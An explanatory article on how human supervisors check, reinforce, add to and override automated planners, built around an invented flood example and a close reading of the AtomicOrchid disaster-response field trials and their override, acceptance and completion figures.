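# How human supervisors check, reinforce, add to and override automated planners

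## What can a human supervisor do with a planner's decision?

An automated planner is software that decides which person, vehicle or program should do which task, and in what order. Researchers have built planners that send responders to casualties and route unmanned vehicles, and warehouses use planners to organise daily work. AI agents, which are language models with tools for tasks such as editing files or running commands, also make plans and carry them out. The supervisor is the person who is responsible for the planner's decisions and can intervene in them. Studies of supervision count how often supervisors check, reinforce, add to or override decisions, as evidence of how much work oversight takes and who actually controls the team.

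This section uses one invented example throughout. A town has flooded, and four responders face three tasks. Two people must move the residents out of a care home, one must carry insulin to a clinic, and one must inspect a bridge. The planner uses everyone's location, and each task's location and required skills, to search for the allocation that finishes the work soonest. It sends Ana and Ben to the care home, Carla to the clinic and Dev to the bridge. This is one plan with three assignments, where an assignment is one task given to particular people. Ruth, the supervisor, watches a map at headquarters.

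Real planners work from inputs not much richer than these. AtomicOrchid was an outdoor game, played with phones, in which teams rescued targets from an imaginary radioactive cloud. *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?* (Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2016) describes the game's planner, which combined the players' positions and health with the locations of targets and safe zones and a forecast of the cloud. The planner then looked for assignments that would rescue the most targets with the least walking. There were too many possible situations to find an exact answer in real time, so it computed an approximate one.

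Ruth is still needed because the planner's model can leave out facts that matter. Suppose Ana has been on her feet for eleven hours, the road to the clinic is under water, and the council has just decided that a pumping station matters more than the bridge. None of this is in the model, so the plan still scores as the best available. Fischer and colleagues give tiredness and road blocks as their reasons for letting people reject assignments. Wu, Ramchurn and colleagues (2015), in *Agile planning for real-world disaster response*, start from the premise that no planner can consider every human preference and real-world attribute, so people will sometimes reject its plans.

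An obvious reply is to improve the model, with fatigue sensors and live road reports. That would help with Ana and the road. It would help less with the council. Ferguson, Allen and Miller (1996), in *TRAINS-95*, a paper on a system that planned rail routes in conversation with a human manager, argue that goals and preferences change while the planning is going on, and that designers mostly cannot extract them in advance and write them into the software. In their sample dialogue the system warns that bad weather at Toledo will add five hours to a trip. The manager accepts the delay without giving a reason, and nothing in the software specified whether time mattered. Ferguson and colleagues conclude that even a perfect route planner would still have needed the rest of the system, the part that takes in a person's objections. (Their problems were toy ones, so this is an argument with an illustration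 attached, not a measurement.)

The other reason is responsibility. Wilkins, Lee and Berry built monitoring aids for Army units and for teams of robots (*Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, 2003). In both settings a human remains ultimately responsible for what the team does, even with better sensors.

### Four acts

Ruth can do four things with the planner's decision.

The supervisor can **check** the decision by clicking on Carla's assignment and looking at it on the map. This counts as a check whether or not she then does anything, and the responders can't tell that she has looked.

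A supervisor can **reinforce** the planner's decision by repeating or endorsing its instruction, for example by saying "Carla, please go to the clinic as instructed." This doesn't change the plan, but it may still matter because people in the field don't always follow software, and some will act sooner when a person asks them to.

She can **complement** it, by adding something that does not contradict it: "Carla, when you reach the clinic, use the back entrance."

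A supervisor can also **override** a decision by replacing, cancelling or contradicting it. Ruth replaces a decision when she swaps Ana with Carla to give Ana the lighter job, and cancels one when she calls off the bridge inspection. She contradicts one when she tells Dev to go to the pumping station while his phone still directs him to the bridge. Dev then has two conflicting instructions, and a careful study records the override and whether Dev obeys it as separate facts.

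Whether a supervisor's instruction complements or overrides a planner's decision depends on how much the planner has decided. If the planner gave Carla only a destination, "take the north road" adds to the instruction. If it also gave her a route through the underpass, the same words override it. The TRAINS-95 dialogue has both cases within a few lines. The system asks for a route from Atlanta to Syracuse, and the manager supplies one via Charleston and Pittsburgh, which is a complement. The system then draws a route that runs into construction delays at Cincinnati, and the manager asks for Charleston and Buffalo instead, which is an override. Little can be concluded from how often this happened, because the number of overrides always depends on the planner's quality as well as the supervisor's temperament, and Ferguson and colleagues had deliberately weakened the route planner to force the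 manager to step in. They limited it to short segments and a random choice of path.

### On the loop and in the loop

The effect of Ruth's actions depends on what happens if she does nothing. In an on-the-loop arrangement, the plan takes effect unless she intervenes, so the four responders get their instructions at once and set off even if she is away. In an in-the-loop arrangement, the plan takes effect only after she approves it, so the responders don't set off while she is away.

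People use "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely, so Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose causal definitions. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without them. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but they can prevent or change them. Baum and Laux compare the in-the-loop human to a gate and the on-the-loop human to a switch. One person can be both at once. For example, Ruth might have to approve who goes where, while the planner picks the routes by itself unless she changes them. She is then in the loop for assignments and on the loop for routes.

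The distinction goes back to the study of supervisory control, in which a person monitors a machine that can run by itself for a while, and occasionally redirects it or takes over. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people operate underwater vehicles and manipulators from a distance, and a scale of ten levels of automation is named after the pair. In the version most people now cite, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it acts and informs the person only if asked, and at level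 9 only if its own rules call for a report. At level 10 it acts alone.

Baum and Laux point out that the scale treats the step from 5 to 6 as just another increment, although the person's role changes there from gate to switch. That seems right, and it affects what can be counted. Ruth has to click to agree at level 5, so her agreement is always recorded, whereas at level 6 it leaves no record. Vetoes are also more disruptive at level 7 than at level 6, although both levels are on-the-loop, because Ruth has to call Dev back from wherever he has got to instead of stopping him before he leaves.

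Researchers still use the scale. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applies it to data-analysis software and reports only five of the ten levels in the systems reviewed. At the highest of these five, the software acts and then informs the user.

TRAINS-95 comes from the related tradition of mixed-initiative planning, in which a person and software build the plan together, each contributing what it does best. Ferguson and colleagues describe a cycle of four steps: pick a goal, gather constraints on the solution, generate a plan as early as possible, then "criticize, correct or accept" it. The person's criticism is an ordinary part of planning, and an override does not mean that anything has gone wrong. AtomicOrchid also drew on this tradition, but Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues (2016) found that its commanders drifted towards a supervisory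 role once they had a planner.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) redefines the scale for AI agents by the user's role, and the roles differ in which of the four acts they allow. An operator runs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator can edit the agent's plan directly and take over its work at any time. A consultant can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may have no way to edit the output or take control. An approver deals only with actions that need a sign-off and obstacles the agent cannot get past. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency stop. So if a study finds that observers never add to the agent's plan, that is because the interface gives them no way to do so.

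### How researchers count the acts

Checks are the hardest to count, and the usual evidence is clicks. In AtomicOrchid's on-the-loop version, the commander could press a button to display one assignment at a time, and the software logged each press. But a click count misses many checks, since Ruth can see from the moving dots on her map that Carla is heading for the clinic without opening anything. It also includes presses where she looked away a moment later. An eye tracker records where on the screen her eyes rest, so it catches looks that involve no click, but Ruth can look at an assignment without working out whether it makes sense.

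The aids that Wilkins and colleagues built monitor incoming reports and alert the user when something threatens the plan, for instance when a team member is late or out of position. The user is meant to look at the display only when an alert comes. A supervisor with a good alerting aid will therefore make few checks, but may still be supervising well.

Evidence that a supervisor reinforced or complemented a planner's decision comes mostly from messages. Fischer and colleagues sorted the commander's messages by speech act, meaning what the sender is doing by sending them. An assertive states how things are ("the underpass is flooded"), and a directive tells someone to do something ("Dev, go to the pumping station"). The analyst then judges whether each directive repeats, extends or contradicts the planner's instruction. This requires accurate clocks, because if the planner revises its plan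 every minute, a directive that contradicted the plan when it was sent may repeat it by the time anyone reads the message. Assertives are also hard to classify, because "the underpass is flooded" orders nothing, yet Carla may well turn round when she reads it.

A count of instructions also leaves out most of what people say when they plan together. Ferguson and colleagues informally classified an hour of talk between people solving transport problems. Suggesting courses of action made up only 23% of the talk, evaluating and comparing options 25%, and establishing the state of the world 13%.

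Overrides are easiest to identify when the interface has a control for them. The in-the-loop version of AtomicOrchid let the commander drag people and targets into new assignments and stop an assignment under way. It also had a "keep" box, which made the planner preserve an existing assignment when it drew up a new plan. Ticking the box endorses the planner's earlier decision, but if the planner has just proposed something else for the same people, it also rejects the new proposal. A researcher therefore has to choose whether to classify it as reinforcing or overriding the planner.

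### One log, several override rates

The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of decisions that the supervisor could have overridden. Both numbers depend on what the analyst chooses to count.

Suppose Ruth works for two hours, and in that time the planner issues 20 plans of three assignments each, or 60 assignments in all. Of these, 36 repeat what people are already doing and 24 are new. Ruth opens 12 of the new assignments. Twice she swaps people between two tasks, and twice she cancels a task, each time in a different plan. These four acts change six assignments (two for each swap, one for each cancellation), all among the 12 she opened.

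| Unit of counting | Calculation | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments issued | 6 of 60 | 10% |
| Plans issued | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| New assignments | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Assignments Ruth opened | 6 of 12 | 50% |
| Hours worked | 4 acts in 2 hours | 2 per hour |

Every line is correct. Ruth let 90% of the planner's assignments stand and changed half of those she looked at, so an advocate of the planner could cite the first figure and a sceptic the second.

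If the planner revises its plan twice as often and Ruth does exactly what she did before, she faces 40 plans and 120 assignments. Her override rate falls to 5% per assignment and 10% per plan, although she trusts the planner no more than before. Her overrides per hour and her 50% override rate for assignments she opened don't change. Those two measures also have weaknesses, since there is little to override in a quiet hour, and the 50% would rise if she opened only the assignments that already looked wrong to her.

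The right unit for a rate depends on the question. A rate per hour suits questions about workload, and a rate per new assignment suits questions about how well the planner's judgement matches the supervisor's. A rate per plan is natural where one click approves everything pending, as it did in AtomicOrchid's in-the-loop version. Rates from different studies are comparable only if they use the same unit, and often they do not.

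Some interventions never appear in the log. Before the shift, Ruth might forbid the planner to send anyone through the underpass. Baum and Laux class this as anticipatory control, because she sets limits on the planner's decisions in advance and then refines them as she sees results. The log then shows fewer overrides, since she no longer has to make them at the underpass, but her influence over the team is no smaller and may be greater.

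### What silence means

In most logs, supervisors do not respond to most of the planner's decisions. Suppose Ruth does not respond to Dev's assignment to the bridge. She may have looked at it and agreed, she may not have looked, or she may have disagreed but had no workable way to stop it.

A supervisor may be unable to override a decision because the interface is poor or there is too little time. In AtomicOrchid's on-the-loop version, the commander could intervene only by sending text messages on a public channel, and Fischer and colleagues report that players often ignored, missed or misunderstood these messages. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency braking, which is over before a driver could correct it. Decisions like these don't belong in the denominator of an override rate, because nobody could have overridden them.

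Agreement and inattention are harder to tell apart, since a good plan has the same result either way. Baum and Laux argue that watching silently still has value even when it doesn't change the decision, because the supervisor would have vetoed a defective one. But a log can't show whether a silent supervisor would have done so.

Requiring approval doesn't remove the ambiguity, because a person can approve without thinking. The speed of an approval is a poor guide to whether any thought went into it. In one AtomicOrchid session, the commander confirmed an assignment two seconds after it appeared, but video from headquarters shows that the commander and a colleague had picked the same target for the same team a minute and a half earlier. In a log, that approval looks like rubber-stamping. Other quick approvals in the same trial came with no discussion, and some of those let through needless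 reshuffling of teams. To find out whether Ruth has thought about a plan when she stays silent, a researcher needs to watch what she looks at, or include a bad plan among the good ones and see whether she stops it.

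## How often did the commander intervene in the AtomicOrchid disaster trials?

In one trial of AtomicOrchid, made up of two half-hour sessions, the commander checked the planner's assignments 57 times, or about once a minute. The commander reinforced the planner's instructions six times, added to them five times and overrode them five times. The planner issued 51 assignments, so the commander overrode about one in ten. The responders themselves refused 11 assignments, and they carried out only five of the 16 instructions that headquarters gave about who should do what.

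Three papers from the 2010s describe the same two sessions. *Social Implications of Agent-based Planning Support for Human Teams*, a 2014 conference paper by Jiang, Fischer and colleagues, concentrates on the responders. *Human–agent collaboration for disaster response*, by Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues, counts the commander's actions. It appeared online in February 2015 and in a journal issue dated January 2016, so citations give either year. A third paper, by Fischer and colleagues, describes the trial more briefly before reporting a later one. The planner was a purpose-built search program, and everyone communicated by text message.

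### The game

Each session lasted 30 minutes and had eight responders. The sessions took place on a university campus, in an area of about 400 by 400 metres with a lake, buildings and lawns. Most of the 16 responders were students, and the researchers paid them £15 each.

The researchers randomly gave each responder one of four roles: medic, soldier, firefighter or transporter. There were 16 virtual targets to rescue, four each of victims, animals, fuel and uranium. Two people with the right roles had to stand next to a target and then carry it to one of two drop-off zones. Fuel needed a soldier and a transporter, for example, while an animal needed a medic and a soldier, so a soldier who had just delivered fuel might need a different partner for the next job. The researchers designed the task this way because they were studying how teams form and break up.

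Meanwhile, a virtual radioactive cloud spread over the campus. Exposure reduced a responder's health, and too much put them out of the game. Each responder's phone showed a map of colleagues and targets, but gave only the radiation reading at their own location. The commander at headquarters had a dashboard showing the whole cloud and everyone's position and health. The responders therefore depended on headquarters for warnings. The designers intended this, so that responders and headquarters would talk often.

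### The planner, step by step

Each time the planner runs, the game server sends it the current game state. The planner first assigns pairs to the targets they should fetch, then computes paths.

The first step is hard because there are so many possible allocations. Eight people can form four pairs in 105 ways, and those pairs can go to four different targets out of 16 in 43,680 ways, which makes about 4.6 million allocations for a single moment. The role rules eliminate most of them, but the planner also has to consider what each remaining allocation leads to. For example, a pair that takes the nearest target now may find that the cloud has covered the next one.

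To handle this, the planner treats the game as a multi-agent Markov decision process. This is a standard way to describe a series of decisions under uncertainty, and its central equation is usually written like this:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here s is the current situation and a is a joint choice of action for all the responders. R(s, a) is the immediate reward, which in this game is the targets rescued minus a penalty for walking. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the choice leads to situation s′, and the sum covers all the situations that might follow. A situation's value is the reward from the best available choice plus the average value of whatever comes next. The probabilities account for responders who may arrive late or fail. The planner solves the equation only approximately.

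Looking ahead made a large difference in simulation. Jiang and colleagues compared the planner with a myopic method, which neglects later steps, and a greedy one, which grabs whatever looks best at each choice. The planner completed 71% of tasks and all its simulated responders survived. The myopic method completed 65%, but only a quarter of its responders survived. The greedy method completed 41% and lost everyone. (Simulated responders go where the planner sends them, and the field trial was partly a test of what happens when people don't.)

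The server splits the planner's plan into individual assignments. Each responder's phone shows their partner's initials and the target's number and rough direction, such as north or east. The pair chooses its own route. Each responder can press a button to accept or reject the assignment.

The planner makes a new plan for the whole team when a pair completes a rescue or somebody rejects an assignment, so a rescue at one end of the campus can break up a pair at the other. After a rejection, the planner does not offer that responder the same target again for a minute. It replanned 25 times over the two sessions, or about once every two and a half minutes. The commander could not trigger a new plan or change an existing one.

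### What the commander did

Ramchurn and colleagues counted 57 checks, each a press of the button that showed a responder's assignment as a yellow line on the map. That is one press every 63 seconds on average.

The other three acts were messages. Headquarters sent 147 messages in the two sessions, of which Jiang and colleagues classed 50 as assertives and 68 as directives. Only 16 of the directives concerned who should do which task. Ramchurn and colleagues divided these into six that reinforced the planner's instructions, five that complemented them and five that overrode them.

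The commander made five overrides against 51 assignments, a rate of just under 10%. If each override was in a different plan, 20% of the 25 plans had one, which is the highest possible share. The 51 assignments average only about two per plan, although eight responders make four pairs. Presumably the researchers didn't count assignments that repeated what a pair was already doing, and some responders got no task. If so, the 10% is a share of new assignments, and it would be lower if they had counted repeats.

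In the one session without a planner, the commander sent 43 directives about task allocation, or one every 42 seconds. With the planner, the commander sent an average of eight per session, or one every three and three-quarter minutes. This drop of about 80% is consistent with the shift towards a supervisory role that Ramchurn and colleagues describe.

Because the planner handled allocation, the commander had more time to monitor the situation and send warnings, work for which only headquarters had the information. Of the 147 messages, 131 were not about allocation, and most of those gave the radiation cloud's location or a way around it. A typical one was "Radiation cloud is at the east of the National College." The commander still sent a message about every 25 seconds.

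The commander may not have had much control to lose to the planner when directives fell from 43 to eight. In trials without a planner, Fischer and colleagues found that headquarters had little direct influence on what the teams did. The responders mostly picked their partners and targets by talking to whoever was standing next to them, and usually did not acknowledge messages from headquarters. Some of the 43 directives probably went unacknowledged too. If so, the planner took over much of the commander's messaging, but much of the control it gained came from the responders.

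### What the responders did with the planner's instructions

The responders followed 30 of the 51 assignments, or 59%. They accepted 24 by pressing a button and rejected 11. The other 16 got no full response because one or both responders in the pair never pressed a button, but six of these still ended in a rescue, so they count among the 30. The teams rescued 23 of the 32 targets, only two of them without an instruction from the planner.

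Whether they followed an assignment depended heavily on what it asked them to give up. Jiang and colleagues break the figures down as follows:

| What the assignment required | Issued | Followed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new task for a pair already together | 23 | 21 | 91% |
| A new partner, after finishing a task | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| A change in the middle of a task | 18 | 4 | 22% |
| All assignments | 51 | 30 | 59% |

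Ten of the 11 rejected assignments interrupted a task. One team became so annoyed that its members agreed to ignore the planner altogether.

Distance mattered at least as much. Responders followed only one of the 17 assignments that paired people who were out of each other's sight. They rejected 11, which were all the rejections in the trial, and ignored the other five. They followed 29 of the remaining 34 assignments, or 85%.

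The two explanations overlap, because most of the rejected assignments involved both an interrupted task and a distant partner. The published totals let us separate them roughly if we assume, as seems safe, that pairs already together could see each other. On that assumption, 11 assignments involved a nearby partner and either a change of partner or an interruption, and the responders followed eight of them. With a distant partner, they followed one of 17. So people were fairly willing to change their arrangements for someone they could see. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that a planner could avoid many refusals by pairing people who are near each other, even if that meant more walking.

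### The social cost of re-forming teams

The video recordings show what went wrong in these cases. One player, identified in the papers as LT, had just dropped off a target and was standing with three others when the commander suggested that she run to target 10, "if you think you have the stamina". The planner could not query players about their stamina. Four seconds later it assigned her target 16 with a different partner. When somebody in the group proposed going for 10, she said "Mine is 16." The commander then withdrew the suggestion, and the planner reassigned her to target 15 with NW, who was out of sight.

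LT did not set off. She paced at the edge of the group while the others discussed what to do next, and didn't answer when NW messaged to ask where she was. She left only when another player told her that NW was looking for her, and even then she accepted an offer of company. She reached NW two minutes later, but the planner had already given NW another task.

Jiang and colleagues call this kind of delay a hidden social cost. The planner's model counts only the walking when a responder leaves one partner to join another. But responders also have to get away from a group without being rude, find someone they may never have met, and abandon a job they have started. *Explore social issues around planning support agent through mixed reality game*, a 2014 project poster by Jiang, Fischer and colleagues, adds that responders did not explain their actions to team members who were far away. A pair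 would discuss a rejection with each other but never contact the people it left without a partner.

In a second episode, AW received five assignments in two minutes. The first sent him with HB to target 44. They had walked for 13 seconds when headquarters announced that 44 was out of reach, and they stopped. Four seconds later, the planner sent AW to the same target with KD instead and gave HB a new partner. The players all switched partners. AW and KD had been on their way for 25 seconds when the planner swapped the pairs back. KD pointed out that they could decline and carry on, and both rejected the change. AW then got two more assignments in quick succession, each with a different new partner, while KD got none. AW went to look for the latest partner, and KD followed him.

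The planner probably switched the pairs back and forth because the two arrangements scored almost the same. If swaps carry no penalty, even a tiny reduction in distance is enough to trigger one. A planner that counted each swap as, say, an extra minute of walking would have kept AW and HB together unless the new arrangement saved more than a minute.

Rejections could also cause problems for other players. Each one could bring a new plan for everybody, so a pair that refused to split up could interrupt people elsewhere, who might then refuse in turn. Six of the 25 replans came from rejections. Players seemed unaware that their rejections could affect others. Some expected a rejection to restore the previous arrangement or bring a new partner for the same target, when in fact it ruled out the target for a minute and reopened everything else. Ramchurn and colleagues warn that the flexibility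 they gave people in dealing with the planner could lead to poor performance if left unchecked.

Jiang and colleagues suggested that the planner avoid interruptions and, when it does split a pair, give both members new partners at once. AW and HB had parted without argument when that happened, whereas KD objected when only AW received a new assignment. Jiang and colleagues also suggested showing responders how a rejection affects everyone else. Wu and colleagues describe simply replanning after each rejection as inefficient. In Fischer and colleagues' method, the planner first finds the best plan assuming everyone will agree, then uses it to prepare an alternative for every possible combination of refusals. This makes refusals easier to handle, but it doesn't help the person left waiting for a partner.

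The responders were not necessarily right to refuse. Someone who won't leave a half-finished job may keep the team from making a rescue elsewhere, and the trial could not show what would have happened if they had obeyed. Jiang and colleagues treat the tension between plan and team as a trade-off for the designer, not simply as an error in the planner's model.

### Why headquarters struggled to overrule the planner

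The responders carried out five of the 16 allocation instructions from headquarters (31%), compared with 59% of the planner's. The planner had an advantage because its assignments appeared on the phone of the person concerned, with buttons to press, while the commander had only the public message channel. The commander's messages also had no effect on the planner, so an override lasted only until the next plan. When headquarters ruled out target 44 and the planner assigned it again four seconds later, AW followed the planner, saying, "I got it again, so, let's try."

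By contrast, the planner did have to follow a responder's rejection, at least for a minute, so even the most junior person on the field had a veto that the commander lacked. Jiang and colleagues conclude that headquarters could not effectively override the planner.

The comparison between 31% and 59% is a little unfair to headquarters, because the commander may have stepped in mainly where things were already going badly and instructions were harder to carry out. On the other hand, six of the 16 instructions only repeated the planner's. The papers don't break down the five successes by type of instruction, but if the responders followed the repeated instructions at their usual rate, those would account for three or four successes, leaving one or two for the ten instructions that added something or disagreed.

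In interviews, the people at headquarters said they felt they were supporting the planner rather than taking control. The override rate of one in ten is consistent with this, and might mean that they thought the other nine assignments in ten were fine. The rate could also be low because the commander noticed that overrides had no effect and stopped sending them. The log data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The project's next trial gave the commander real control over assignments, partly in response to this problem.

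### How much weight the counts can bear

Two sessions provide very little data. If each assignment were an independent trial, five overrides in 51 would be compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 21%. The assignments were not independent, because one commander's habits could shape half the data, so the real uncertainty is wider. The fall from 43 directives to eight is measured against a single comparison session. Fischer and colleagues also list other improvements introduced with the planner, such as numbered targets and time-stamped messages. If the comparison session used the older interface, some of its 43 directives may have been attempts to explain which target the commander meant.

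In each session, a different colleague of the researchers ran headquarters. Jiang and colleagues explain that they wanted to imitate an experienced headquarters, which is reasonable, since a student new to the dashboard would have spent the half hour learning it. But a colleague may know what the planner is good at, and may want the trial to demonstrate its abilities. Either would lower the override rate. The project's 2014 poster reports seven field trials, some of them with professional responders from the organisation Rescue Global, but the players in the two sessions that produced these intervention counts were mostly students.

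The figure of 57 checks is too low because it leaves out any time the commander looked without clicking. It averages slightly more than one click per assignment, but the commander may have checked the same worrying pair several times and others not at all.

The count of five complements is the least certain of the four. Like Ramchurn and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues find that six of the 16 messages are consistent with the planner's instructions and five override them, but they describe the other five as forward planning rather than complements. In their example, the commander tells DP and SS to head for target 20 "as soon as you can", before the cloud gets there. If the planner then assigns the pair to target 20, the commander has only anticipated the plan, but if it sends them elsewhere, the commander has overridden it in advance. If all five were overrides, the override rate would double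 to 20%.

The count of complements also leaves out messages that seem to belong in it. One message told NK and JL to approach a drop-off zone by way of targets 10 and 09. The planner had left the route open, so the message complemented its instruction. Jiang and colleagues give it as an example of an assertive, although it reads like an order. Because so many of the commander's messages were about safe routes, a count that included such messages might find dozens of complements instead of the published five. The commander would then look much more active, although the number of overrides would be the same.

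The papers also contain some numerical errors. Fischer and colleagues write that six of the 68 directives concerned task allocation, then refer to "the 16 directives" in the next sentence. The other two papers give 16, and the breakdown adds up only with that number. Jiang and colleagues say that ten of the 11 assignments that interrupted a task were rejected, but their table has 18 such assignments. Their statement elsewhere that ten of the 11 rejections involved an interruption fits the table. They also say that 118 messages gave warnings and safe routes, but that is the total number of assertives and directives, including the 16 about allocation, so the correct figure is at most 102. None of these errors changes the main result, but it is worth checking any number quoted from the trial against the others.

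In the project's next trial, the commander had to approve each assignment, and Fischer and colleagues counted approvals, edits, cancellations and overrides instead of repeating the four-way count. Those categories suit an interface with buttons for each, but they don't show how often the commander only looked at an assignment or added to it.

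## What changed when the commander had to approve every assignment?

Headquarters overruled the planner much more often. In the in-the-loop trial of AtomicOrchid, headquarters held back 11 of the planner's 45 proposed assignments, or 24%, compared with about 10% in the on-the-loop trial. The responders accepted and completed a larger share of the assignments that reached them, but they rescued about the same share of the targets. The gains in acceptance and completion are hard to attribute to the approval step because so much else changed between the trials.

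### The new controls

Fischer and colleagues built the new version to give headquarters the influence it had lacked. Two people worked there, labeled HQ1 and HQ2 in the transcripts. HQ2 watched the same map of players and radiation as before, while HQ1 ran a new screen for assignments. The planner no longer replanned by itself after each rescue or refusal. Instead, HQ1 pressed a button to request a plan, and the proposed assignments appeared in a "pending" column that the responders couldn't see.

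HQ1 could approve the plan, which sent every pending assignment to the phones at once, or switch to an editing mode and drag different people or targets into place. The software allowed only assignments that had the right pair of roles for the target and put nobody in two places. For assignments already under way, HQ1 had the "keep" box and a stop button. Each assignment also had its own text channel, so HQ1 could send extra details to only the two people concerned.

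Responders could still press accept or reject, but a rejection no longer forced a new plan. It became a request that HQ1 could grant or ignore.

### What headquarters did with the plans

The planner made 45 assignments, and headquarters added five by hand. Headquarters approved 34 of the planner's assignments without editing them, along with its own five. The responders accepted 30 of these 39 and rejected one. In the other eight cases, one or both members of the pair never responded. While the work was under way, headquarters cancelled five assignments and overrode five.

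*A Disaster Response System based on Human-Agent Collectives* (Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues, 2016) reports that headquarters approved 39 of 45 assignments in the same trial, which would be 87%. However, the 39 approvals include the five handmade assignments, while the 45 proposals do not. Headquarters approved 34 of the planner's own 45 assignments, or 76%.

The ten later interventions could raise the override rate above 24%, but at least two of them apparently affected assignments that headquarters had made itself. Headquarters therefore overruled between 11 and 19 of the planner's 45 assignments (24% to 42%) at some stage. Ramchurn and colleagues report that headquarters made these later interventions through the chat, although there was a stop button. They describe interventions that "resulted in" a cancellation or an override, so the count may leave out messages that the responders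 ignored.

The responders completed 28 of the 39 assignments they received. If headquarters' ten interventions each ended a different assignment, they account for ten of the 11 that were not completed. In the on-the-loop trial, responders refused 11 assignments and headquarters overrode five. In this trial, responders refused only one, while headquarters held back 11 and intervened in as many as ten others.

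### Agreeing, correcting and rewriting

Headquarters usually agreed with the planner. In a case that Fischer and colleagues call typical, headquarters took two seconds to approve a target it had already picked for the same pair. HQ2 had seen where the pair was taking its current target and suggested this one next, so the planner's proposal only saved HQ1 from entering the choice by hand. A high approval rate is therefore poor evidence that the planner was directing the team, since headquarters would have given at least some of the same orders without it.

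The pair waited 18 seconds between their drop-off and HQ1's approval. In a similar episode from the on-the-loop trial, a pair received their next assignment 7 seconds after a drop-off, because nobody had to request or approve it.

HQ1 also used the "keep" box to stop the planner from reassigning another pair, CE and KH. They were apparently on their way to target 03 but had not both pressed "accept", so the planner treated them as free. When HQ1 requested a plan, it proposed sending them to target 06. HQ1 was puzzled ("What? Why am I getting?"), then noticed the missing acceptance, ticked "keep" and requested another plan. The new plan left the pair alone, and HQ1 approved it 24 seconds after the first request. CE and KH carried on, unaware of this. In the on-the-loop version, the assignment to target 06 would have gone straight to their phones. Responders using that version followed only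 22% of the assignments that interrupted a task.

HQ1 discarded a plan of three assignments because of an objection to one. The other two assignments, for pairs who really were free, came back unchanged in the second plan, so those four people got their instructions about 20 seconds later than they could have. If the researchers counted every assignment in every plan, this one objection accounts for three of the 11 assignments that headquarters held back, and the 24% overstates how often headquarters disagreed with the planner.

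The third episode went badly. At the start of one session, while the responders waited in a drop-off zone for their first tasks, HQ1 requested a plan and almost immediately called it "stupid". HQ1 spent half a minute replacing three of the plan's four targets with the three closest to the radioactive cloud, and explained the idea to HQ2 only after confirming the changes: "I think we should get the far ones first." Two players "died" trying to rescue a target from the cloud. Headquarters had to cancel two assignments, and only one of the three changed assignments ended in a rescue.

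The idea made some sense, because the cloud was spreading and the targets nearest to it would probably become unreachable first. But the planner already had a forecast of the cloud and everyone's health, and HQ1 could not see what it had computed from them. The editing screen checked that each pair had the right roles, but not that they would survive the trip. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the planner could simulate an edited plan and point out hazards before the commander confirms it. That would have been useful here, though nobody carried out the original plan, and that plan might have gone wrong too.

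If these three rewritten assignments are among the five that headquarters made by hand, at most three of those five succeeded. At least 25 of the 34 assignments that headquarters approved unedited succeeded. Five assignments are far too few to show whether the commander or the planner made better assignments, but these results give no reason to think that the commander did.

### Approvals that looked careless

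Commanders sometimes approved needless reshuffling quickly and without discussion. Fischer and colleagues interpret this as complacency, which they describe as failing to notice a system's occasional mistakes after learning to trust it. They don't report how many approvals were like this. The lack of discussion is weak evidence of complacency, because HQ1 also corrected the plan for CE and KH without consulting HQ2. The needless reshuffling is better evidence, because ticking the "keep" box could have prevented it, but a commander might have looked at the plan and decided that a shorter walk was worth a change of partner. As a remedy, Fischer and colleagues consider involving the commander more in planning, but they warn that this could overload the commander.

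### Did approval improve the results?

Fischer and colleagues report significant improvements in both acceptance and completion, and these improvements are large. They look smaller, or disappear, with other reasonable measures:

| Measure | On the loop | In the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, of assignments sent to responders | 24 of 51 (47%) | 30 of 39 (77%) |
| Completed, of assignments sent to responders | 21 of 51 (41%) | 28 of 39 (72%) |
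| Completed, of all assignments proposed | 21 of 51 (41%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Targets rescued | 23 of 32 (72%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Targets rescued per session | 11.5 | 14 |

The second and third rows differ only in whether they count the 11 assignments that headquarters held back. In the on-the-loop trial, every assignment went to the responders, so the bad ones counted as failures, whereas in the in-the-loop trial headquarters removed some assignments before they could fail. For a responder who wants to know whether an instruction is worth following, 28 of 39 is the right figure, because an approval step is meant to weed out bad instructions. The right figure for how much of the planner's output ended in a rescue is 28 of 50, which reduces the gain in completion from 31 percentage points to 15.

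The share of targets rescued didn't rise at all. This is not quite a fair comparison either, because the later sessions had 20 targets each instead of 16, and the teams rescued more of them in the same half hour. With more targets in an area of the same size, the next one is usually closer, which makes each rescue quicker, but there are also more to get through before time runs out. (Ramchurn and colleagues give 20 targets for all four sessions. That would cut the on-the-loop share to 58% and favour the new arrangement, but the 71.8% that Fischer and colleagues report fits 23 of 32.)

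The statistical tests make the result look firmer than it is. Fischer and colleagues ran a t-test on each of the first two rows, and both gave t = 3.04 and p = 0.003. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two arrangements were equally good. With all 50 proposals in the denominator, the same test on completion gives a p-value of about 0.14, well above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

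Both calculations also treat the assignments as independent, which they were not. The same 16 people carried out every assignment in a trial, and one decision at headquarters could make several assignments fail, as HQ1's strategy of going for the far targets did. The arrangement changed only between sessions, and each arrangement had only two sessions. Even if both in-the-loop sessions had beaten both on-the-loop sessions, luck alone would produce that result one time in six.

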